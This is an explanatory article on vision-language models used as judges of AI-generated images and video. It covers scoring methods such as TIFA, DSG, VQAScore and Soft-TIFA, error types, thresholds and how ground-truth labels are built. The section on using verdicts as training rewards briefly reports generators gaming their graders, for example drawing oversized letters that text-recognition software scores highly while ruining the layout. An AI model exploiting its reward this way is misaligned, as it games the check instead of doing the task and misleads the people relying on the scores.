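# Vision-language models as automated judges of generated images

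## What a vision-language judge does and why generated images need one

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that accept photographs run on VLMs. Since about 2023, researchers have also used VLMs as judges, to grade images that other AI models generate. A program gives the VLM a generated image and a question about it, then counts the answer towards a score.

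Suppose a developer wants to check one detail in a generated image of a kitchen. The developer gives the judge the image and the question "is there a red mug on the table?", and the judge answers "yes" or "no". The model that made the image is the generator. The red mug on the table is the feature, which can be anything whose presence one can ask about: an object, an attribute such as a colour, a count, a spatial relation or an event. The judge's answer for one feature in one image is a verdict, usually either present or absent.

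The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that researchers often use as judges. Its design is typical of VLMs. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe small patches of it. A connecting network then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token, the unit of input that a language model works on. Finally, a large language model processes the image tokens along with the words of the question and writes an answer. The model writes this answer the same way it writes any other text, without looking the mug up in a list of known objects. A user can therefore ask about almost anything, but the reply can be fluent and wrong.

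### The kinds of image that judges grade

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Generators take different kinds of input, and what counts as a correct picture depends on the input.

A text-to-image generator receives only a written prompt, such as "a kitchen with a red mug on the table". The prompt fixes a few features and leaves the rest open, so an unmentioned kettle is not an error. An editing model receives an existing picture and an instruction, such as "make the mug red". The judge then has to check both that the mug changed colour and that the rest of the kitchen stayed the same. In *GenArena* (2026), a VLM compares edited images in pairs, and one criterion is how strictly the result follows the instruction. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes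 an editing benchmark that also separately rates changes beyond the requested one.

In video, a feature can be an event, such as a hand lifting the mug, and a single frame may not show whether it happened. *Omni-Judge* (2026) traces the use of VLMs on video back to early trials with GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used VLM. It notes that nearly all such judges still work on silent footage, although newer generators also produce sound.

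World models also generate video, but their task is to predict how a particular scene continues, for instance after the camera turns or a robot moves, so there is a reference for what the frames should show. He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma (2026), in *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, built such references from 360-degree video. They cut out an ordinary camera view in which an object, such as a motorcycle, leaves the frame, and gave the model only that view. They then asked the model to render the scene from an angle at which the motorcycle should be visible, since the full recording shows that it was still there. A generated frame passes their permanence test only if tracking software can follow the object into it and a VLM confirms that the object is present.

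### Earlier ways of grading

Human ratings remain the standard against which researchers check every automatic method, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark for text-to-image models, collected 6,000 annotations to cover 1,200 images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) needed 23,226 annotations to test eight generators on the original benchmark's 553 short prompts. Fatigue also limits how much each person can rate. Wu and colleagues report that *ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark with human ratings, employed 22 expert annotators, had three of them rate each image, and capped each annotator at 200 samples a week. At that pace, the whole team finishes fewer than 1,500 images a week. Sorting the 20 million candidate images for the training data of Step1X-Edit, an image-editing model, would have taken the same team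 about 260 years.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) requires no raters. It runs a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones through an image-recognition network, then measures the distance between the two distributions of feature vectors. A small distance means that the generated set resembles the real one. FID ignores the prompt, as Ghosh and colleagues noted, and it cannot score a single image, because one image has no distribution. FVD, its video equivalent, which *Open Evaluation Agent* (2026) lists beside it, has the same limit. FID is still the usual metric in research on image generation, but Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured it on several hundred networks and found it unsteady even for its own purpose. Retraining a network from the same recipe with a different random seed moved FID 3.2 times as much as drawing fresh images from a fixed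 network did. They advise treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive.

CLIPScore does grade single images against a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for checking captions, and researchers later applied it to generated pictures. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. One network turns the image into a vector *v*, the other turns the text into a vector *c*, and the score depends on the angle between them:

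CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

This was fast, at roughly 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. But a single similarity number misses most of what the mug question is about. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) explained that CLIP can ignore word order and so confuse "the moon is over the cow" with "the cow is over the moon". Lin traced the fault to CLIP's training, in which the model had to tell a correct caption from a small set of unrelated ones. Recognising the main objects was usually enough, so CLIP didn't learn the finer details. A red mug on a white table and a white mug on a red table may therefore score much alike. CLIPScore was also weak on counting. In the human study by Ghosh and colleagues, its agreement with annotators on counts was 22 points below that of their detector-based method.

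Object detection was the main alternative at the time. An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises, and software can then count the boxes or compare their positions. The detector in GenEval could recognise only the 80 object categories of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Those categories include "cup" but not "mug". Checking colour required a second model, and the detector could fail on clip art or overlapping objects of the same type.

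A VLM can be asked about an image in ordinary language, with the object, its colour and its position in one sentence. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings of how well generated images matched their prompts. CLIPScore had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.08). GPT-4V reached 0.49, close to the 0.50 between human raters, although it did worse on edited images. According to Wu and colleagues, most new benchmarks for image generation relied on VLM judges by 2026, but these judges cost orders of magnitude more per image than the older metrics and make errors of their own.

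### Two places for an error

Those errors matter because a score for generated images depends on two comparisons. The first compares the judge's verdict with the image, to check whether the judge is right about the red mug being in the frame. The second compares the image with the scene it should show, to check whether the mug should be there. The judge can fail at the first and the generator at the second, independently. The mug can be present or absent, and the judge can report either, which gives four combinations. What each implies about the generator depends on the prompt or reference scene.

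| In the frame | Verdict | The judge's result | The generator's result if the scene requires the mug | The generator's result if the scene excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Present | Correct | Correct | Hallucinated content |
| Mug | Absent | Miss | Correct | Hallucinated content |
| No mug | Absent | Correct | Missed content | Correct |
| No mug | Present | False alarm | Missed content | Correct |

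The word "hallucination" is ambiguous here because people use it both when a judge reports a mug that isn't in the image and when a generator adds a mug that doesn't belong there. In the table, "false alarm" refers to the judge's error and "hallucinated content" to the generator's.

An automatic score records only whether the judge's verdict matches the prompt. If the prompt requires a mug and the judge reports it absent, the score drops by the same amount whether the generator left the mug out or the judge overlooked it. The generator also gets credit for a mug it never drew if the judge mistakenly reports one. When the prompt excludes mugs and the judge overlooks one in the image, the generator's error goes uncounted.

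The two kinds of judge error can also cancel out. Suppose 100 frames should all contain the mug, but only 90 do. A judge that misses nine of the 90 mugs and reports one in the ten frames without a mug gives the generator a score of 82. Another judge misses five mugs and reports five that aren't there, so it gives the correct score of 90 despite ten wrong verdicts. To tell such cases apart, someone has to establish what each frame contains without relying on the judge. The result is the ground-truth label, and precision and recall measure how the verdicts differ from it.

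Kamath and colleagues report a case in which an object detector acted as the judge. The prompt was "a dining table", and Bagel, a 2025 generator, drew one correctly. The detector had been trained on COCO photographs, which mostly show dining tables from above and surrounded by chairs or people. It labelled the table a bench, so the software returned "no dining table found" and the failure counted against Bagel.

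Such cases can make up most of the recorded failures. In *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering text-to-image generators, GenEval's detector-based grading rejected 227 images. The researchers had GPT-5.5, a much newer model from OpenAI, grade the same images again. It accepted 190 of them (84%) as meeting the requirements, which left only 37 as the generator's failures. These counts are estimates because GPT-5.5 is itself a VLM, and any images it wrongly accepted would inflate the 190. The audit also covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how many bad images had passed.

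Replacing the detector with a VLM removes the fixed list of categories, but the VLM may still answer from expectation rather than from the image. A model trained on many kitchens, for example, may report a mug on a kitchen table because mugs are often found there. To guard against this, the judge prompt in *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), written for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, includes an explicit instruction to rely on what is visible and not to assume missing objects. Only tests against labels can show whether such instructions work, and Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) argue in *FineGRAIN* that benchmarks for VLMs have lagged behind the complexity of the scenes involved.

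### What the verdicts are for

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used. A benchmark averages thousands of verdicts into one score per generator and ranks the generators by score. Scattered errors partly cancel in the average, but errors that affect one generator more than another remain and can reverse a ranking.

Filtering acts on each image separately, so a judge's errors cannot cancel out. Developers of image models now generate much of their own training data and use judges to decide what to keep. For Pico-Banana-400K, an image-editing dataset (Wu and colleagues), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every edit on four criteria. Compliance with the instruction made up 40% of the total, and only edits above a threshold went into the set. Filters vary widely in strictness. Step1X-Edit kept 5% of its 20 million candidates after a series of checks that included VLM scoring, while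 FLUX-Reason-6M, another dataset, kept 75% of 8 million. Rejecting a good image wastes some computing time, but accepting a bad one puts it into the training data for the next generator. Ordinary users can also filter images on a small scale, as when Lin had a VLM score three candidate pictures from DALL-E 3 and kept the best.

Verdicts can also serve as a reward in training. The generator produces images, a model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reward models for images and video that score outputs singly or in pairs. The generator can learn to exploit any systematic error in the reward. If a judge accepted any red blob as a mug, for example, training on its verdicts would favour red blobs. Wu and colleagues report that when text-recognition software graded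 the text in edited images, models could raise their scores by drawing oversized letters, which the software recognised easily but which ruined the layout.

Researchers therefore also use judges to check for tendencies that a generator develops in training. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of text-to-image models that improve on their own outputs, the VLM InternVL3.5-38B answered four yes/no questions about visual styles not specified in the prompts. It checked every evaluation image, and 400 images at the start of each training round.

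## How a question about an image becomes a verdict

The red mug took only one question, but most prompts ask for several features at once. An example from the benchmark GenEval 2 is "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". An atom is the smallest part of a prompt that someone can check separately, and Kamath and colleagues count five here: the pigs, their colour, their number, the sheep and the relation "jumping over". Small words such as "a" and "and" don't count.

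A typical grading program splits the prompt into individual details and writes a question about each. It shows the judge the image with each question, then combines the answers into one score. Several methods follow this pattern, but they can give the same image very different scores.

### Writing the questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to pick out the elements of each prompt and write two questions about each element, guided by 15 worked examples. One question should get a "yes" if the image is faithful, and the other has the element itself as its answer. For a prompt that specifies three pigs, the questions would be "are there three pigs?" and "how many pigs are there?", the second with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second language model then answered every question from the prompt alone, and the program discarded those where its answer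 differed from GPT-3's. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only seven unreasonable.

A visual question answering (VQA) model, which is a VLM that gives short answers about images, then answered the questions from the generated image. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

TIFA = (1/*N*) × Σ [*âᵢ* = *aᵢ*]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *aᵢ* is the expected answer to question *i*, and *âᵢ* is the judge's answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a generator draws three pink pigs standing beside a sheep. If the judge gets one yes/no question per atom and reads the image correctly, it answers "yes" to four questions and "no" to the one about the jump, so the image scores 4/5, or 0.8.

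To separate the judge's errors from the generator's, Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions for 126 images. The best VQA model, mPLUG, matched their answers on 84.5% of the questions. When mPLUG's answer differed from the expected one, the error was mPLUG's in fewer than a quarter of cases and the generator's in the rest. This breakdown excludes cases where mPLUG wrongly gave the expected answer.

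False alarms matter because "yes" is the expected answer to every yes/no question about the pigs, so a judge that always said "yes" would give every image full marks. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found a milder version of this problem. Three generators averaged between 80.5% and 83.9% when PaLI, a VQA model from Google, answered the questions, but between 59.1% and 66.2% when humans did. TIFA's "how many" questions offer some protection because "yes" isn't among the choices, but they also ask about the same atom twice. Cho and colleagues treat such duplicates as a flaw because they give one part of the prompt extra weight.

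### Questions that depend on other questions

The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired its way of breaking a sentence into simple propositions. A language model makes three passes over the prompt. It lists the atoms, turns each into one yes/no question, and records which questions make sense only if the answer to another is "yes". For the pigs, the result would look like this:

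| Atom | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | Are there pigs? | – |
| Pink | Are the pigs pink? | Pigs |
| Three | Are there three pigs? | Pigs |
| Sheep | Is there a sheep? | – |
| Jumping over | Are the pigs jumping over the sheep? | Pigs, sheep |

The last column is there because VQA models will answer questions about things they have just reported absent. Cho and colleagues show an image made from the prompt "a car playing soccer". The model answered "no" to "is there a car?" and "yes" to "is the car playing soccer?". Under DSG, the program skips a question when one that it depends on has failed, and counts the skipped question as a "no". If *vᵢ* is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the score is

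DSG = (1/*N*) × Σ (*vᵢ* × Π *vⱼ*)

where *j* runs over the questions that question *i* depends on. Suppose a generator draws three pink pigs jumping over a fence, with no sheep in sight. The judge may notice the leap and answer "yes" to the last question. Counting every answer separately gives 4/5. DSG gives 3/5, because without a sheep there is nothing for the pigs to jump over.

Cho and colleagues tested this rule against human answers to individual questions. PaLI's answers matched the human ones on 73.8% of questions when skipped questions counted as "no", 71.4% when the program dropped them from the total, and 65.2% when the program ignored dependencies. Some of the gain from using dependencies may come from the labels, since annotators could mark a question as invalid if its object was missing. The correlation with people's 1–5 ratings of whole images barely changed (0.571, 0.561 and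 0.570). Dependencies therefore help when checking a single feature but make little difference when ranking whole images.

### One question for the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt into separate questions can lose some of its meaning. If two of three pigs are pink and the third is brown, "are the pigs pink?" has no clear answer. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues applied DSG to "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". It produced questions such as "is the someone talking on the phone?", which don't specify who is angry and who is happy.

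Their own method, VQAScore, leaves the prompt whole. The program puts it into a fixed question: "Does this figure show 'three pink pigs jumping over a sheep'? Please answer yes or no." It then reads a probability instead of a written answer. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

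If the probability of "Yes" is 0.55 for one image and 0.95 for another, the judge will normally write "Yes" for both, and the difference is lost. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on Winoground, a test with 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions in a set typically use the same words in a different order, and a method earns a point only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Chance gives 16.7%, and people reach 85.5%. VQAScore reached 46.0% with CLIP-FlanT5, a VQA model that the researchers trained for the purpose, but only 15.3% when the program just checked whether the model wrote "Yes". Using probabilities also raised the score for DSG's separate questions from 9.8% to 28.3%, still well below the score for the single question.

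VQAScore also depends on how the question is worded. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* tests 16 versions of the question on Winoground in its supplement. CLIP-FlanT5 scored between 40.8% and 46.5%, but LLaVA-1.5, another open model, varied more, from 18.2% to 35.0%. When CLIP-FlanT5 was asked to answer "correct or wrong" and the score was the probability of "Correct", its result fell to 18.0%. Two VQAScores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge and the same question wording.

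The main drawback for someone who wants to know about a single feature is that the method gives one score for all five atoms. A score of 0.2 doesn't show whether the sheep is missing or the pigs are standing still. The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, which GPT-4V's interface didn't provide at the time. GPT-4o returns such values, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it is unclear exactly what they represent.

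### Combining the probabilities of the atoms

Soft-TIFA, the method that Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, keeps TIFA's separate questions but reads probabilities, as VQAScore does. The benchmark builds its prompts from templates, and the same templates produce one question per atom, so no language model can leave an atom out. The judge assigns the expected answer to question *i* a probability *pᵢ*, and the program combines these in one of two ways:

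Soft-TIFA (arithmetic mean) = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*

Soft-TIFA (geometric mean) = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean falls sharply if any atom has a low probability, so it suits a benchmark that counts an image as correct only if every atom is correct.

The table below compares the methods on three images, using invented probabilities. The third image matches the prompt, but one pig is half hidden. In this example, TIFA and DSG use one yes/no question per atom and count a probability above 0.5 as "yes". The VQAScore row comes from a separate question, so it can't be calculated from the rows above it.

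| | Pigs standing beside the sheep | Pigs jumping over a fence, no sheep | All correct, one pig half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Pink | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sheep | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Jumping over the sheep | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| **TIFA** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **DSG** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| **VQAScore** | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
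| **Soft-TIFA, arithmetic** | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **Soft-TIFA, geometric** | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The arithmetic mean doesn't separate the first image from the third, although only the third is correct. The geometric mean and TIFA both do, but a small change in one probability would erase the difference in TIFA scores. If the judge had given the third image's jump a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.55, the image's TIFA score would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.80, the same as the first image's. Its geometric mean would have dropped only from 0.77 to 0.74.

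If the atoms were independent, the first image's chance of being fully correct would be the product of the five probabilities, about 0.08, not their geometric mean of 0.61. The results for GenEval 2 show the same kind of gap. For images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean averaged 44.6%, but annotators found every atom correct in only 31.0% of the images. The arithmetic mean was 82.8%, much closer to the 84.4% of atoms that annotators judged correct. The geometric mean is therefore better suited to ranking images than to estimating how many are fully correct.

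### From a probability to a verdict

A filter or a checklist needs a definite "present" or "absent", so the program counts any probability at or above a chosen threshold as "present". When "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, reading the judge's written answer is equivalent to using a threshold of about 0.5.

Suppose the judge receives ten images with the question about jumping. In five of them the pigs jump over the sheep, and the judge gives those images probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. In the other five they don't, and the probabilities are 0.70, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

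| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 |

None of the three thresholds removes both kinds of error. Someone filtering training data may accept the three misses at 0.75 to avoid any false alarms, while someone searching for every image that might contain a forbidden object would choose 0.25.

Changing the threshold can also compensate for a judge that is biased toward "yes" or "no". On Winoground, Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was "no", which suggests raising the threshold. On GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA shows the opposite bias for verbs such as "jumping over". Across four recent generators, human annotators judged 65.0% of the verbs correct, whereas Soft-TIFA gave them an average score of 31.4%. A lower threshold for verbs might recover some of the misses, but only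 if the judge still gives higher probabilities to images that show the action than to images that don't, and the averages don't show whether it does.

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure this ability to order images. As the threshold moves from 1 down to 0, the curve plots the share of present features that the judge reports (recall) against the share of absent features that it wrongly reports. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the feature gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen image without it. The ten images above form 25 such pairs, and the judge orders 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

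Kamath and colleagues used AUROC to compare the methods on GenEval 2, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge for all of them. An image counted as correct if a human annotator had ticked every atom. Soft-TIFA scored 94.5% with the geometric mean and 93.0% with the arithmetic mean, while VQAScore scored 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. This means that out of 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect image, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean ranked about 5 or 6 in the wrong order, and VQAScore between 7 and 8.

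This ranking depends on the judge. With Qwen2-VL, an older model from the same family, Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore grew to six points (93.0% against 87.0%). With GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead (91.2% against 90.6%). The prompts probably matter too. GenEval 2's templates produce sentences that split cleanly into atoms. Many captions in Winoground do not, and VQAScore did far better than DSG on that benchmark.

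An AUROC of 94.5% may also overstate how well Soft-TIFA separates good images from bad ones for the same prompt. Many of the pairs compare images from different prompts, and long prompts are much harder to satisfy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 58% of the three-atom prompts fully right but only 4% of the ten-atom prompts. A score based only on prompt length, lower for longer prompts, would therefore order many pairs correctly. And because the labels cover whole prompts, the comparison doesn't measure how reliable the verdict on any one atom is.

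### Other ways to answer

A judge can also fill in a checklist, which gives a definite verdict for each feature. *SimWorlds* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade animated scenes that AI agents build from written prompts in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The judge, GPT-5.5, receives the prompt and five evenly spaced frames from the clip. It writes an item for each object, relation and action that the prompt names, then marks objects as present or absent, relations as holding or violated, and actions as happened or missing. An object that has fallen apart beyond recognition counts as absent. Two fixed lists cover technical quality and aesthetics. The score for each group is the share of its items that pass, and the overall score is the average of the group scores.

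For the pigs, such a list would show that the sheep was present and the jump missing, and anyone with a label could mark each entry as correct, a miss or a false alarm. It wouldn't show how close the judge came to the opposite answer, and it would cover only the items the judge selected. SimWorlds has no separate group for colours or counts, so the wording of the object items would need to include "pink" and "three". Five sampled frames also leave gaps, so a scene with faked motion could pass the checklist as long as each frame looked right. SimWorlds scored 0.82 on the checklist and a rival system, VIGA, scored 0.78. On an automatic audit that read the physics settings in the Blender files, SimWorlds scored 0.87 and VIGA 0.67.

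Many judges give a number on a scale instead, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. In VIEScore, the judge first writes a short rationale and then gives several sub-scores from 0 to 10. Some of these (α) rate how well the image follows its instructions, and the others (β) rate how natural and undistorted it looks. The overall score uses only the lowest of each kind:

VIEScore = √(min(α₁, α₂, …) × min(β₁, β₂, …))

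If the image of pigs beside the sheep got 7 for following the prompt, 8 for naturalness and 9 for lack of distortion, the result would be √(7 × 8), or about 7.5. The 7 could reflect a missing jump, a missing pig or the wrong colour. The judge may explain which in its rationale, but the rationale is free text and may not cover every atom. People don't agree closely on such ratings. Over seven image-generation and editing tasks, Ku and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between GPT-4o's overall scores and human ratings, compared with 0.45 between human raters. Some weaker judges couldn't use the scale at all. BLIP-2, for instance, replied in the correct format but gave every image a zero.

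Lin and colleagues compared VIEScore, which has the judge rate images on a scale, with VQAScore on 800 images that people had rated from 1 to 5. VIEScore with GPT-4V ranked 63.9% of image pairs the same way people did, while VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 reached 71.2%. The two methods used different judge models as well as different formats, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

A third format, which GenArena uses for edited pictures, shows the judge two images and asks which is better. This removes the need to interpret a score such as 7, but the verdict is only relative. The judge picks a winner even when both images lack the requested sheep or both are correct. Its choice is evidence about a single feature only when the images differ in that feature alone.

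The judge can also compare the generated image with a reference image. When a task supplies pictures of particular objects that the result must include, VIEScore has the judge assess whether each object resembles its picture. Some older VLMs accepted only one image at a time, so users had to paste the pictures side by side. Ku and colleagues showed the reference pictures only for the questions about content. For the quality scores, they gave the judge only the generated image so that the other pictures couldn't affect its assessment. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4V failed to explain properly how two similar images differed.

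A reference can expose additions that a list of atoms would miss. If the generator puts a goat behind the sheep, the image still passes all five questions about the pigs, because none of them mentions a goat. A judge given a reference scene without the goat can report the difference. But if its answer to an open question such as "what has changed?" doesn't mention a goat, the image may not contain one, or the judge may have missed it. To get a verdict on the goat, the program has to ask about it by name, once for each image.

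## Where the ground-truth labels come from

To check a judge's verdict on an image, researchers need a ground-truth label that doesn't depend on the judge. The label can come from people who look at the image, a simulator's internal record, the tester's deliberate edit, or a reference scene that the image should match.

### Human raters

People can label any image, but they make mistakes, so researchers usually ask several raters and take the majority answer. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't remove errors that the raters share, such as overlooking the same small mug on a dark shelf.

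Kamath and colleagues used three annotators per image when they rechecked the original GenEval. They asked annotators separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that a badly drawn mug wouldn't count as missing. All three annotators agreed in 85.1% of cases. The rest were two-to-one splits, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 90% of the time. For GenEval 2, they used only one annotator per image because all three annotators in a trial had agreed on 91% of 200 items.

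Raters should also not know which generator made each image, since they may be more forgiving of one with a good reputation. A study can hide this by removing the generators' names and mixing their images in random order.

Disagreement among raters limits what comparing a judge with their labels can show. If raters split two to one, a judge that sides with the minority counts as wrong, even though one of the three raters gave the same answer. When GenEval was new, its detector-based grading matched the human label on 83% of all images and 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. Unanimous images may be easier to grade, but some of the grader's mismatches on the other images probably reflect doubtful labels. A judge's agreement with the labels therefore means little unless readers also know how well the raters agreed with each other. Researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa,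 which corrects for chance agreement.

### How the question changes the label

The labels also depend on what the raters have to do. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had 40 people rate images from four generators, which took 2,675 hours. Half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing datasets, and the other half each tested a particular skill, such as counting. Three raters assessed each image under each of four templates:

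- **Scale:** rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the image is with the prompt.
- **Words:** mark each word of the prompt as aligned or not aligned with the image.
- **Questions:** answer the yes/no questions that DSG generates from the prompt.
- **Side by side:** choose which of two images fits the prompt better.

On the prompts from existing datasets, the templates produced contradictory rankings. The scale and the word marks put Stable Diffusion 1.5 significantly ahead of Google's Imagen, while the questions and the side-by-side choices put Imagen significantly ahead. A judge that reproduced either ranking would look reliable or unreliable depending on which human ratings it was compared with.

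Each template has its own weaknesses. On the scale, three raters gave the same flawed image of a raccoon holding a cat scores of 2, 3 and 4. With word marks, raters had to assess words with little visual meaning. For a phone "placed on a bench", all three were unsure whether the image showed a bench, but they disagreed about how to mark "on a". The questions failed on negation. The prompt "a church without a steeple" produced the question "does the church have a steeple?", so the right answer for a correct image was "no", but only "yes" counted as correct in the scoring.

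Wiles and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the prompts from existing datasets, alpha ranged across generators from 0.66 to 0.82 for word marks, 0.57 to 0.72 for questions, 0.36 to 0.78 for the scale and 0.39 to 0.54 for side-by-side choices. When the researchers kept only the skill-based prompts on which raters agreed well, all four templates ranked the generators alike. However, selecting for agreement tends to remove long, complex prompts, because raters disagree most about those. Among the prompts from existing datasets, those with the highest agreement averaged 54 characters, compared with 173 for those with the lowest.

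The best labels for checking verdicts on single features come from a template that asks about each feature separately. A rating of 3 for the raccoon can't be used to check whether a judge was right to report a cat.

### Simulators, edits and reference scenes

A simulator keeps a record of every object and its position, and draws each frame from that record. A program can therefore read exact labels from the record without any raters. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple grid world and hides the record from the judge. However, the record can include objects that aren't visible in the frame, such as a mug behind a kettle, so the program also has to calculate what is visible.

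Image and video generators output pixels, with no record of the objects shown. Simulator labels can therefore show how well a judge reads rendered frames, but the judge may do worse on generated ones, where objects can be smeared or half formed in ways that a renderer never produces. Scenes built in 3D software do come with a record. The Blender files in SimWorlds list their contents, and Liu and colleagues leave the physics check to an automatic audit of those files because they consider VLMs unreliable at it.

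Known edits can supply labels for any image. The tester changes one feature of a good picture and shows the judge both versions. If the edit removes the only mug, the correct answer to whether the picture contains a mug changes from yes to no, so a judge that gives the same answer for both versions must be wrong about one of them. The edits need checking, because editing software may change too much or too little. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) used AI models to plan and make the edits, then had people pick out those that were too obvious or shouldn't affect the score. Such tests show which changes a judge can notice, but not its error rate in ordinary use, because the tester chose the errors and an image generator may make different ones.

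A reference scene shows what the generator should have depicted. *Agentic Real2Sim* (2026) converts recordings of real robots into simulations and has VLM judges compare four moments from each simulation with the same moments in the recording. A judge starts from 10 points and subtracts up to 4 if the robot handles the wrong object, 3 if the object ends up in the wrong place, 2 for a wrong action and 1 for a wrong final gripper position. A score of 8 or more is a pass. Three judges each score up to five candidate simulations, and the episode receives the highest score any judge gives. Unlike with a majority vote, a single overly generous score is therefore enough for a pass.

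The reference shows what should be in the frame, but it doesn't label the generated frame. If the judge reports a missing mug, someone still has to look at the generated frame to find out whether the generator left the mug out or the judge overlooked it. The reference may also show only one of several acceptable outcomes, for example when a dropped mug could break or bounce.

### What wrong labels do to precision and recall

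The benchmark POPE shows how much damage label errors can do. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether VLMs report objects that aren't there. Its images are photographs, but its questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", are ones a judge also has to answer about generated images.

POPE takes its labels from COCO. For each of 500 photographs, it asks about three objects that COCO lists as present and three that it doesn't. One version of the test uses unlisted objects chosen at random, a second ("popular") uses the ones that are most common overall, and a third ("adversarial") uses the ones that most often appear alongside the listed objects. Each version has 1,500 questions labeled "yes" and 1,500 labeled "no".

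For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs by consensus as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". They found that 9.3% of the original "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. COCO's annotators had mistaken parsley for broccoli and a scooter for a motorcycle, and missed people behind glass and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

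The two kinds of label error affect different measures. Precision is the share of "present" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of present features the model reports. If the label wrongly lists broccoli, a model that correctly answers "no" appears to have missed it, which lowers its recall. If the label wrongly omits a person, a correct "yes" counts as a false alarm and lowers precision. Excluding ambiguous cases, a flawless model would score only 89% recall and 98% precision on POPE's original labels.

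Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models on both sets of labels and removed the ambiguous questions from the corrected set. POPE ranks models by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The table shows averages over the three versions of the test.

| Model | Precision, original → corrected | Recall, original → corrected | F1, original → corrected | Rank, original → corrected |
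|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 87.1% → 84.8% | 93.5% → 99.0% | 90.1% → 91.3% | 1 → 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 93.9% → 93.1% | 86.3% → 95.3% | 89.9% → 94.2% | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 95.2% → 94.9% | 83.1% → 93.4% | 88.7% → 94.1% | 12 → 2 |

The original labels favoured models that readily answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, and its recall under the original labels was 93.5%. A model that answered every question correctly, and "yes" for every ambiguous object, would have reached only 90.7%. About 40 of the InternVL2.5-26B answers counted as correct must therefore have matched errors in COCO's annotations. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" less often, had 254 "no" answers counted as misses under the original labels and 78 under the corrected ones.

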